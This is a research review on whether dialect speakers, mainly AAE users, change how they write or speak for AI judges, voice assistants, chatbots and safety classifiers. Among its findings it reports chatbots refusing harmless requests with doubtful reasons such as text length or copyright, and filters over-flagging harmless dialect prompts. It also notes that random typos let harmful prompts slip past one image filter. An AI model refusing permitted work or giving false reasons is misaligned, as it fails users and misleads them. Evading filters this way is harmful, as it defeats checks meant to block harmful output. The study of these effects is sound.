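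None of this work measured dialect. Participants mostly chose points on a scale or ranked traits, so there is no writing to examine for AAE features. People who think AI values logic may also think it values "correct" grammar, but Goergen and colleagues didn't ask. A researcher could easily adapt their design by recruiting AAE speakers and replacing the ranking with a short written statement.

The University of St.Gallen's press release, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), warns of a loss of diversity in thinking styles and personality, and quotes De Bellis as saying "We become what we believe AI wants to see". The experiments show only that people changed how they described themselves for one assessment. Participants who switched from an AI judge to a human one a few days later became less analytical again.

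### Longer captions and more pasting

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to caption 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told some workers that a graduate student would decide the bonuses and others that ChatGPT would. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for that photograph. Workers with ChatGPT as their judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94).

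The researchers conclude that workers produce more output, but of lower quality, when they expect an AI judge. The increase in output is clear, but the drop in quality depends on the grader and on whether one adjusts for length. ChatGPT and human graders both graded every caption, regardless of which judge the worker expected. ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for a human judge (6.32 out of 9, against 6.05), while the human graders gave slightly higher grades to those written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97). After adjusting for length, both gave lower grades to captions written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

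Adjusting for length is debatable, because the judge affected the length and a longer caption may be a better one. The human graders seem to have thought so, since they gave about one more point for each extra 100 characters. The safer conclusion is that people wrote more for ChatGPT, and that their captions were worse than the length would predict.

Almog and colleagues suspect that workers expected a human to prefer concise captions. If so, the workers were wrong, because human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. This fits Goergen and colleagues' finding that people adapt to their beliefs about the judge.

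The study didn't measure dialect either, but two of its results are relevant to language. Workers deleted about as many characters when ChatGPT was the judge as when a human was, which is weak evidence against people editing their writing more for a machine. They also pasted text into 20.1% of captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% for a human. Some of that text probably came from chatbots, which write Standard English by default. A machine judge could therefore receive more standardized text even if nobody changed how they write.

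But the pasting result depends on relatively few people. Twenty-six workers pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions and produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. Having a few more such workers in one group than in the other would make a big difference to the result.

### AAE speakers and voice assistants

Studies of dialect speakers using technology have the opposite limitation. They address dialect, but nearly all of them concern machines that misrecognize speech. In the Across Acoustics podcast interview *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, the linguist Zion Mengesha describes a study in which five major companies' speech recognition systems made up to twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. People have good reason to change how they talk to such a system, whether or not they feel judged.

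The AAE speakers Cunningham and colleagues interviewed described switching to Standard English before the device got anything wrong. Some typed instead of speaking. One had a Google Home speaker but left talking to it to a daughter "or somebody". Another felt that using the technology meant having to "change me" and decided this was "just not worth the effort". A study of usage logs would miss people who give up like this.

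One interviewee's complaint about typed text comes closer to a penalty. Grammarly, a writing assistant, had received every word correctly but still marked the interviewee's AAE as a mistake. "Why is it assumed that when I type AAL, it's a typo?" the interviewee asked, using another name for AAE, and added, "I meant what I said." The paper doesn't report whether the interviewee then changed the text, so this is evidence of annoyance but not of a shift toward standardized language.

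Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight of them (93%) said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. One said it usually worked to "talk real clear" and avoid slang.

The 93% can't be used to estimate how common this is among African Americans. From a larger group of survey respondents, the researchers chose 30 who had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke caused them. Almost anyone who believes that will have tried speaking differently. The participants' disagreement about the reason is more informative. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

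The diaries also show that being misunderstood by a speech recognizer can hurt in much the same way as being judged, even though the software isn't judging AAE. Two-thirds of the participants felt bothered by having to change their speech, a third felt angry and 17% felt self-conscious. The researchers point out that people report similar emotions, such as frustration, anger and anxiety, after discrimination.

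For *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) asked 30 Black adults aged 50 and over in lower-income areas of Chicago and Detroit to put health questions to a Google Home. More than half had never used a stand-alone voice assistant, but some assumed in advance that they would have to speak something closer to Standard English. One compared this with what Black Americans do every day, saying "it's kind of like a code-switching". Others replaced words such as *gonna* and *fixin*, or dropped a question once the device failed to understand it.

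Many of the failures had nothing to do with dialect. All but two participants had trouble waking the device, often because they said "Hi Google" or just "Google" instead of the required "Hey Google" or "Okay Google". The device also cut people off mid-question. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age does, but they had no comparison group of white older adults, who might have had the same problems. Their study is better evidence of what participants expected and felt than of what caused the errors.

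Those expectations make an early switch weaker evidence that someone fears a penalty. These older adults had been switching for other people for decades, and some carried the habit over to a device they had never used.

### Slower and flatter speech

Cohn and Mengesha (2024) and two colleagues measured speech directly for *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, whereas interviews and diaries depend on what people notice and remember. They recorded speakers of African American English making everyday requests, such as asking for a weather forecast, to three imagined listeners: a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. The participants were 19 Black adults who had all had problems with voice technology, according to *Machine Listening* (2024), AIP Publishing's press release about the study.

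People spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant than to either imagined human. People change their speech a lot for strangers of any kind, so the comparison with a stranger shows that the assistant had an effect beyond that. Nobody answered the participants, so they weren't copying a voice they had just heard or correcting a recent error. In the release, Cohn describes this way of speaking as a set "mode" that people adopt to be better understood.

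How much people adjusted did not depend on how often they reported errors in daily life. The study could hardly have detected such a link, though, so this is little evidence that misunderstandings don't cause the adjustment. As Cohn explains on Across Acoustics, most participants said that technology misunderstood them most or all of the time, which left too few people with good experiences to compare them with.

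The study also doesn't show whether anyone moved away from AAE, because it measured speech rate and pitch variation rather than grammar. Cohn leaves specific AAE features for later work. Other groups slow down for machines too. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both age groups lengthened their sentences and raised their pitch for a smart speaker, and it cites earlier studies with similar results for speech rate. People also tend to speak more slowly and loudly in background noise. The slowing is therefore probably a general response to a listener who may not catch everything. The flatter pitch could instead be an imitation of how people imagine a machine talks.

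### What typed conversations can show

Typing removes accent, pitch and speaking speed, and a chatbot can't mishear a typed word. If people still adapt, they must do it through word choice, grammar and style.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for this in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. The study covers up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. It uses a measure of convergence that compares how often someone uses a feature *in reply to a message that has it* with how often they use it in general:

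$$\mathrm{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1)$$

Here *A* writes a message, *B* replies, and *t* is a feature such as "contains an article". The value of *a* is 1 if *A*'s message has the feature, and the value of *b* is 1 if *B*'s reply has it. Suppose 20% of a user's replies to ChatGPT contain a negation such as *not*, but 28% do when ChatGPT's message contains one. The user's convergence score for negation is .28 - .20, or .08. A score of zero means the user uses the feature as often after ChatGPT has used it as they do overall, and a negative score means they use it less often.

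Blevins calculated scores for classes of function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, and for 100 common nouns. The table shows the averages for English and for two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and the other of technical support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
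| ChatGPT to users | .068 | .442 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogue | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help, to helpers | .022 | .104 |
| Ubuntu helpers, to people asking | .020 | .103 |

In all eight languages, ChatGPT adapted more than its users did. It converges toward them about twice as much as they converge toward it on function words, and more than three times as much on nouns. On average, users converge toward ChatGPT about as much as people do toward each other, whereas one might expect them to converge much more if they were straining to sound like the machine. Blevins notes one exception, negation, where users scored .081 and people talking to each other scored close to zero. That may be a response to ChatGPT, which converges even more strongly on negation (.213).

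But this measure can't detect a shift that users make before their first message, because the baseline it subtracts is their usual behavior within the chat. For example, an AAE speaker might often leave out *is* when texting friends but never when writing to ChatGPT. Both terms in the formula would then be zero, and so would the score. Somebody who has never spoken AAE would get the same score. To detect the shift, a researcher would need something the same person wrote elsewhere.

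A smaller problem is that the function-word classes aren't designed to pick up dialect. "He be running" and "He is running" would probably count as the same, because both have an auxiliary verb. Another is that a long message is likely to contain at least one word from nearly every class, so if users write longer messages after longer replies, their scores will rise even if they aren't adapting their style.

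Blevins also found no consistent trend in convergence as a conversation goes on. It rose in some languages and fell in others. Chen and coauthors studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o and found that users increasingly matched the chatbot, but only in their personal pronouns. Both results may be right, since the studies measured different things. A user who adapts by the same small amount to every message could still end up sounding more like the chatbot.

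WildChat is observational, so it can't show how people would have written to a chatbot with a different style. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) varied the style at random. Participants had to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot that was either warm and encouraging or brief and businesslike. People were more satisfied with the friendly version and did better with it, though those who got plain written directions and no chatbot did best. Participants' own writing adapted little to the chatbot's style overall, although particular features changed. The chats were short and goal-directed, and people had little reason to think about style, so longer conversations could turn out differently.

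### Choosing a language before typing

*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what people decide before they start typing. The study involved 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students chatted with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick for five minutes about university and five minutes about local food and culture. They could write in any language and switch at any time.

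English dominated both chats. Of the students, 83% said they preferred the creole with friends and 74% with family, while 60% preferred Dutch at university. With AI, 67% preferred English, which wasn't the leading language in any other part of their lives. The students seem to shift to English before they send the first message, and Blevins's measure would not detect this.

One reason may be that the students expected worse answers in the creole, since a model has much less text to learn from in it than in English. Bush and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Choi and coauthors in which multilingual people avoided languages that they didn't expect a conversational agent to handle. But the chatbot also opened every conversation in English, so some students may have used English to match it. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Parekh and coauthors, which found that people adapt to the way a chatbot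 mixes languages.

The topic of the chat had the opposite effect. The share of messages in the creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the university chat to 24% in the culture chat. This rise wasn't statistically significant in the whole sample, but among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5 it was larger, from 3% to 22%, and significant. So even people who normally use English with AI may return to their own language when they talk about their culture. Whether AAE speakers do something similar is unknown.

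Students switched languages about 1.3 fewer times for each additional point of familiarity with AI on a five-point scale. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned that English works best. That's plausible, but fewer switches don't necessarily mean more English, since someone who writes only in Papiamentu never switches either. The students didn't report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, although the survey questions on comfort worked badly.

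The comparison with dialect has limits. A chatbot that is poor at Papiamentu may fail to answer, whereas most AAE messages are easy to understand even for people who speak only Standard English. AAE speakers should therefore have less need to switch to be understood when they type. If they still switch, habit or fear of a penalty becomes a more likely explanation.

### Pleasing a judge or getting through

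None of these studies told anybody that a safety filter was checking their words. The table gives the motive that each one best supports.

| Study | What people changed | Motive it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goergen and colleagues | How they described themselves | Pleasing a judge |
| Almog and colleagues | Length, time and pasting | Pleasing a judge, or caring less about a machine's opinion |
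| Cunningham and colleagues | Speech to voice tools | Being understood |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Speech to voice tools | Being understood |
| Harrington and colleagues | Speech and wording | Being understood |
| Cohn and Mengesha | Speed and pitch | Being understood |
| Blevins | Function words and nouns | Neither, since this is mostly unconscious |
| Derner and colleagues | A few features of their writing | Neither |
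| Bush and colleagues | Choice of language | Being understood, or following the chatbot |

The closest evidence here on how people avoid a penalty comes from people trying to please a judge, which isn't quite the same. Applicants and workers were competing for a place or a bonus, so they had a reason to stand out. The best a chatbot user can get from a safety filter is no intervention. That might make people less willing to adapt their language, or more cautious and bland, and we can't tell which from either experiment.

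Some people use standard language with machines for reasons other than avoiding a punishment or repairing a misunderstanding. Harrington and colleagues mention earlier research in which non-native speakers used Standard English with voice assistants to practice it or to come across as upwardly mobile. These speakers valued the standard variety itself, so a fairer classifier or a better speech recognizer wouldn't give them any reason to stop using it.

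## What users notice of moderation and how they respond

A safety classifier can change how people write only if they notice it or suspect it's there. Most of the evidence on what people notice comes from TikTok, where moderation can cost people income, which gives them a reason to study it. Researchers know much less about chatbot users.

### What a flagged person sees

Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Black TikTok creators for *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*. When TikTok removes a video, it tells the creator the broad violation, such as "hate speech" or "nudity", and the creator can appeal. TikTok sends no notice when it puts a video "under review". One creator finds out by seeing that a video has no views after five minutes and then trying to copy its link, which brings up a message about the review.

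When a platform shadowbans a post, it shows the post to fewer people or to nobody without telling the user. Some creators test for this by looking for their videos from a second account. TikTok denies suppressing Black creators, but its rules allow it to leave a video up and "reduce discoverability" if the video might upset a general audience, according to The Markup's *Shadow Bans, Dopamine Hits, and Viral Videos* (2021). A creator with few views can't easily tell whether TikTok limited the video or people just didn't like it. The processes behind removals on Twitch and Reddit are also largely invisible, according to *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022).

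*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) separates "active" chatbot moderation, which blocks an answer and shows a stock message such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic", from "passive" moderation, which changes the model itself through further training. Users can see that an answer was blocked, but they have no version of the model without the further training to compare with the retrained one.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. Some refusals were apologies and others were error messages, such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk". Sometimes the chatbot did something other than repeat the text.

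The reasons given for refusals were often doubtful. GPT-4.1 refused 166 times in the first run, and 103 of those refusals cited the length of the text, although the GPT models repeated many longer texts. When the researchers shortened the texts, the models still refused some of them as too long. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. A user who believed these explanations would shorten the request or pick another text, and would have no reason to think about dialect.

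### Two hundred harmless prompts

How often a filter makes mistakes also affects what users can learn about it. At the false positive rates Kim and colleagues measured, NSFW-T would flag about 31 of 200 harmless prompts in Standard English (15.58%) and about 65 of 200 in AAE (32.37%). OpenAI's moderation service would flag an average of about 0.4 per 200 in Standard English (0.21%) and 0.2 in AAE (0.09%).

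An AAE speaker would certainly notice 65 flags in 200 prompts, but might not connect them with dialect, because nothing shows the user that the same prompts in Standard English would have been flagged only 31 times. Rewording the flagged prompts in Standard English would reveal the difference fairly quickly, since at least 34 of the 65 would then pass.

Users of OpenAI's service would have almost no flags to learn from. If the flags are independent of each other, about two in three people who send 200 prompts in Standard English would never see one, and about five in six people who send 200 in AAE would never see one either. Hartmann and colleagues describe this service as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT, so its rates are probably a better guide to what chatbot users experience than NSFW-T's are. They are still a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues used photo captions, which are blander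 than many things people ask a chatbot, and because the chatbot can also refuse prompts that the filter doesn't flag.

Rewording could also lead users to believe in a flagging gap that doesn't exist. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the fact that the same chatbot may refuse one prompt and answer another that is nearly identical. A user who rewrites a refused request in Standard English and then gets an answer will naturally credit the rewriting, although resending the original might have worked just as well.

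### When standardizing is worth the effort

Whether a shift makes sense for the user depends on more than the risk of a flag. As a simple rule, a user gains by standardizing a message when

$$(\Delta p \times C) + G > E$$

Here Δ*p* is the extra chance of a flag if the message is in dialect, *C* is the harm a flag does to the user, *G* is the gain in being understood, and *E* is the effort of shifting, including any discomfort about not sounding like oneself.

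Suppose a wrongful flag leads to 20 seconds of retyping and standardizing a message takes 2 seconds. The table applies the rule to AAE, or to dialectal Bangla for BanglaVeilGuard, the research prototype that refused many harmless dialect prompts. For the typed systems, it assumes that the chatbot or image generator understands both varieties equally well.

| System | Extra chance of a flag in dialect | Time saved by avoiding flags | What decides the matter |
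|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 16.8 points | 3.4 seconds | Risk of a flag |
| BanglaVeilGuard | 27–40 points | 5.5–8 seconds | Risk of a flag |
| LatentGuard | 4.3 points | 0.9 seconds | Effort |
| OpenAI's moderation service | -0.1 points | None | Effort |
| Voice assistants | None | None | Gain in being understood |
| TikTok | Unknown | Unknown | Cost of a flag |

The times are invented, and some of the answers depend on them. With LatentGuard, standardizing would pay if a flag cost more than about 47 seconds. With OpenAI's service, avoiding flags could never justify it, because the false positive rate was slightly lower in AAE. (The BanglaVeilGuard figures also come from very small samples.)

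On TikTok, the harm from a flag can outweigh every other consideration. A creator who would lose five hours' work if TikTok removed a video should be willing to take up to 18 seconds to avoid an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of removal. Repeated violations can also lead to a ban. TikTok was a primary source of income for one of the creators Harris and colleagues interviewed, and for someone in that position even a vague suspicion that something will be flagged might be worth acting on.

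The rule leaves out that people act on what they *believe* the extra chance of a flag to be, and most have no way to measure it. It also leaves out how much effort varies from person to person. *E* can even be negative for someone who has written Standard English to strangers since school.

### What users think sets off a flag

Researchers call users' own explanations of how a system works "folk theories." All 12 creators in Harris and colleagues' study believed some version of the "identity strainer theory," Nadia Karizat and coauthors' name for the belief that TikTok's recommendation system filters out people with certain identities. One of them, a comedy creator called Kenan, linked this to dialect, saying that it somehow comes up as hate speech "whenever I use AAVE or slang that Black people will use."

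Kenan's account is the clearest evidence here that a user suspects moderation flags some ways of writing more than others. But he mentions dialect and slang together, so he may have had particular words in mind, and he describes a penalty rather than a change in how he talks.

More often, people suspect that the subject of a post is the problem. Another creator couldn't start a livestream called "Black vegan chat" and concluded that TikTok had banned the word "Black". Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Black users, transgender users and political conservatives reported more removals than others did. Black users' removed posts were often about racism or racial justice, and transgender users' removed posts included ones that moderators had wrongly treated as adult content. Someone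 who thinks a post about racism disappeared because of its subject has no reason to rewrite it in Standard English.

Others blame their appearance or a technical fault. Several of the ten Black women and nonbinary creators interviewed for *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), by Williams, Chen and colleagues, thought that hair and makeup affected how widely TikTok showed their videos. In *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok*, Williams (2023) examined videos by 11 creators and found that some called a sudden loss of viewers a "glitch", which would make waiting the sensible response.

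In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. They asked separately about removal, which users can see, and suppression, which users mostly have to guess at.

| Ethnic group | People | Had content removed | Believed TikTok had suppressed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
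| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black and white respondents reported removals at about the same rate, but Black respondents were more likely to report suppression. TikTok may limit their reach more often, or they may be quicker to suspect it when a video does badly. The numbers are small (nine of the 45 Black respondents reported suppression), and the survey used the word "censorship", which could have encouraged suspicion.

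Users also seem to grow suspicious of moderation without having their own posts flagged. Bisexual respondents were more likely than straight ones to believe that TikTok censors erotic content, although they neither posted more of it nor reported having more of it removed. Ungless and colleagues think the belief comes from other people's stories or from the way society treats queer sexuality. AAE speakers could come to suspect classifiers in the same way. A general distrust of platforms may encourage such beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite work by Samuel Mayworm and coauthors, which found that online abuse left LGBTQ users with little trust in social media companies.

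The survey can't show how many people suspect that dialect triggers moderation, because its list of 13 sensitive kinds of content includes swearing and reclaimed slurs but not dialect. When asked why TikTok removes posts that follow its rules, respondents agreed most strongly that other users had reported the posts.

### Standardizing and its alternatives

This research contains little evidence that users standardize their language. One of the creators Williams and colleagues interviewed said she had tried to be "more careful" after TikTok removed a video for no reason she could see, but that could mean many things besides changing her dialect. Some of the others avoid hashtags such as #BlackTikTok, either to escape restrictions or to reach a broader audience, which removes one sign of identity but doesn't change their grammar. However, none of these studies counted dialect features, so creators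 may have standardized without the researchers noticing.

Users may be more likely to standardize their language when a warning appears before they post. In *Reconsidering tweets*, cited in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Katsaros and coauthors found that showing such warnings on Twitter reduces offensive content. People could be rewording insults or giving up on their tweets, and neither has to involve dialect. But if a classifier with a flagging gap decides who gets the warning, AAE speakers will see it more often on harmless tweets. The warning is also immediate, so if it disappears when they standardize a phrase, they will learn from it much faster than from a video that nobody watches.

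Many users instead invent coded forms, called algospeak. They write "unalive" for "kill", and Williams gives examples of people using emojis or silently mouthing a word on video. She traces the habit to YouTube in the mid-2010s, when creators lost advertising income if they swore or talked about sex. A filter that people want to evade can therefore make their language less standard.

Misspelling helps prompts get past some filters. The share of harmful prompts that NSFW-T caught fell by 3.8 percentage points when Kim and colleagues added random typos, which they matched to AAE for unfamiliarity. One prompt about a family member turning into a "fleshy monster" scored 0.77 with normal spelling and 0.13 with typos. Deliberately disguising the riskiest word might work even better. But with a chatbot, the disguised word has to get past the filter and the model has to interpret it correctly, whereas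 on TikTok the human audience usually knows the code.

Some users respond to moderation by posting less. In the comments Williams examined, users advised each other to hold back their videos until the "glitch" passed. One creator told Williams and colleagues that she had stopped livestreaming because viewers kept falsely reporting her for nudity. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Heung and coauthors in which wrongful removals of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and use the platforms less.

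Whether people edit or give up may depend on how precise the warning is. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) asked participants to imagine how a Reddit user would react to an AI system's estimate that her post could identify her. Editing the flagged parts came up 80 times. Participants also imagined her deleting the post, never posting it or leaving Reddit. The study concerns privacy and a fictional user, so it's only suggestive here. But people can edit a flagged passage only if they know which one it is, and TikTok's notices and most refusals don't tell them.

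Few users seem to leave a platform because of moderation, although the evidence is weak. Only one of the former TikTok users in Ungless and colleagues' survey gave too much moderation as a reason for quitting. But former users made up only 3% of the sample, and the researchers recruited through a filter for people who use TikTok, which would have missed many who had left.

Finally, people protest, as Black creators did in May 2020 over what they called shadowbanning and censorship. According to The Markup, TikTok denied the claims, but in June it apologized to Black users who had felt "unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed". Others protest more quietly, by appealing. One creator told Harris and colleagues that he had appealed every violation because "I was never wrong in the first place".

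Being told how to talk can also make people more determined to talk their own way. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots encouraged Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to be more civil, and one user accused the bot of trying to "enforce namby-pamby speech patterns". An AAE speaker who was told the same thing over a harmless sentence would have better grounds for resentment, and might respond by using more dialect.

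### After a chatbot refuses

Chatbot users have fewer options. They have no audience to rally and usually nobody to appeal to, so they can rephrase, explain themselves, drop the subject or leave.

Kireyev used two large collections of real conversations to measure how often users continue after a refusal, compared with when the same model answered a nearly identical prompt. For about half of the models that he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. For the rest, he found no clear effect. One model seemed to get more engagement after refusals, which he traced to persistent users trying the refused request again.

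A standardizing shift would show up in those retries. A researcher could check whether AAE features in the refused message disappear from the next one. Kireyev's comparison would also provide a control group of users who sent similar messages and got an answer. Like other studies of chat logs, this one would miss shifts made before the first message and couldn't reveal users' motives. But it would cost very little, since Kireyev puts the price of his own method at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

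Refusals can feel like a judgment. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health support, users felt frustrated, insulted and watched when the chatbot misread their intentions as risky. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot took this as a request for medical advice. Users wanted a chance to clarify what they meant. Clarifying usually makes a message longer and more explicit, but it doesn't require a different dialect.

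Other work on self-censorship with chatbots is also about what users say. The university students in *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) worried about privacy and about asking sensitive questions, and often kept using AI but adjusted what they told it. Some people don't hold back much even on delicate subjects. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health and sometimes preferred them to professionals. It remains uncertain how companies' moderation policies classify abortion where it is a crime.

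### An experiment that would test the shift

No known study varies what dialect speakers know about a safety classifier and then measures how they write. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting dialect speakers, as in the voice-assistant studies, and varying what they believe about the assessor, as in the AI assessment experiments.

The study needs adults who write AAE to friends and will donate some recent text messages as a baseline. About 750 people would be enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.25, similar to the smaller effects in the AI assessment experiments, between any two of the three filter conditions below. A further group who write casual Standard English would show whether people are dropping dialect or just becoming more formal.

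All participants use the same chatbot for the same task. The researchers tell a third of them nothing about a filter. They tell another third that a program checks each message for harmful content. They tell the last third this too, and add that the program has wrongly flagged messages in African American English more often than other messages. If only the last group shifts toward standardized English, knowing about the flagging gap matters, not merely knowing about a filter.

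To control for the wish to be understood, the researchers tell half the participants in each of those groups that the chatbot understands AAE as well as Standard English, and tell the other half nothing about this. People who standardize only to be understood should stop when they get that assurance, whatever they have heard about the filter. If the filter warning has the same effect with and without the assurance, a wish to be understood is a poor explanation for that effect. The assurance has to be true, because participants may find out if it isn't.

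The formality of the task must stay the same across conditions. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 annotate AAE written by language models. Participants tended to want mainstream English from the models in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. If they apply the same norm to their own writing, they would use Standard English in every condition when asking for help with a cover letter. Asking for help planning a cookout would leave more room for a difference between conditions.

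The main outcome should be how often participants use an AAE feature when they could, for example how often they leave out *is* where AAE allows it. Linguists who speak AAE should count these features without knowing which condition a message came from, and should count swearing, reclaimed slurs and coded spellings separately from grammar. Message length and the number of dropouts would show whether people write less or quit, and keystroke logs would show whether they typed a dialect form and then deleted it.

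The first message is the cleanest comparison, because the chatbot hasn't written anything for the user to imitate. Later messages could show what happens after a flag if the researchers flag a few at random. They should also ask participants what they believed about the filter, but only at the end, because the question might make people suspicious.

The biggest practical risk is that hardly anyone writes AAE in any condition. Participants know that researchers will read their messages, and that alone could push them toward Standard English. The three filter groups would then look alike even if filters change how people write in private. A small pilot that doesn't mention a filter would show whether participants use enough dialect for a warning to reduce.

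## What the shift does to the help people get

An AAE speaker who switches to Standard English before asking a chatbot a hard question will probably get a slightly better answer. That counts against the simplest version of the worry, which is that standardizing makes AI models less helpful. But speakers who switch can lose things that accuracy tests don't measure, and people who keep writing in AAE get no benefit.

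### The same questions in two dialects

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 test questions in AAE. The questions cover programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and each has a known answer. The rewriters checked each other's work for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no number or condition was missing. On average, the models answered 59.7% of the questions correctly in Standard English and 52.9% in AAE.

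In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) corrected errors in the questions, made them multiple choice, and repeated the test on newer models. All eight models did worse in AAE. The table shows selected results from the two papers.

| Model | Tested by | Standard English | AAE | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lin and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | Lin and colleagues | 82.6% | 78.4% | 24% |
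| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.0% | 41% |
| GPT-o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2% | 86.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | Yang | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| Qwen 27B, step by step | Yang | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |

GPT-5.5's error rate is only about 3 percentage points higher in AAE than in Standard English, but that is still a third higher in relative terms. Better models make fewer mistakes in both varieties, but the ratio between the two error rates hasn't clearly improved.

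GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap, the largest in the table, is also the easiest to shrink. About four-fifths of it came from the planning questions, where the model got 78% right in Standard English and 31% in AAE. When Lin and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, its score on the AAE planning questions rose to 66%, so it could evidently understand most of them when it worked through them.

The originals come from famous public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training, so any rewording could lower their scores, whatever the dialect. Yang has some evidence against this explanation. In nine smaller open models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random typos, odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Memorization probably isn't the main explanation, because even translation, which leaves none of the original wording recognizable,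 lowered accuracy less than AAE did. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the drop well either, since deleting 15% of the letters made the questions harder for the models to predict than AAE did but lowered accuracy less.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found larger gaps on exam questions. They used a language model to convert the questions into AAE, following 11 grammatical rules. Average accuracy across seven models fell by 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology, and 4 on a separate set of logic puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science.

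Some of that may be conversion error. Translating the questions back gave 93.7% semantic equivalence, so a few had probably changed meaning. But synthetic dialect may also understate the effect of real dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) makes this point, citing Lin and colleagues and *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark that covers AAE and Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. Both could be true, because a clumsy conversion can damage a question's meaning and still leave out much of what makes real AAE hard for a model.

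### What the accuracy is worth

The earlier calculations of when standardizing saves time assumed that a chatbot understands both varieties equally well, but GPT-5.5 gives 3.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions when users standardize. If each wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time, standardizing saves about 19 seconds per question. That is more than twice the largest saving from avoiding flags, which was 8 seconds with the Bangla guard model.

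For hard questions, then, users have more reason to standardize their language to be understood than to avoid a filter. But that calculation doesn't apply to everyday requests. Few people ask chatbots to schedule parallel tasks or complete a logical proof, and a request for theater ticket tips has no single right answer. As with flags, users also can't easily notice the gap in answers, because they see the result for only one version of their question.

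The company can narrow the gap without users having to write differently. Zhou and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to answer as an expert teacher or to recognize the dialect. A combination of these cut GPT-4 Turbo's gap from 10.7 points to 4.8, and nearly all of the improvement came from better answers to questions in AAE.

### Plainer explanations

The same study compared the explanations that came with the answers, using the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 when the question was in Standard English and 48.5 when it was in AAE. Cutting about one syllable from every ten words would raise the score by the same amount. All seven models wrote more simply when the question was in AAE, scoring 4.6 to 11.2 points higher. They also used more social and positive words when answering AAE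 questions, and more language expressing certainty when answering Standard English ones.

Zhou and colleagues worry that the models oversimplify when prompted in AAE. They may be right, but a plain, friendly explanation is often better, and an AAE speaker who switches to Standard English may lose it. The main problem is that users didn't ask for their dialect to change the explanation. A student who wants a college-level explanation shouldn't have to switch dialects to get it.

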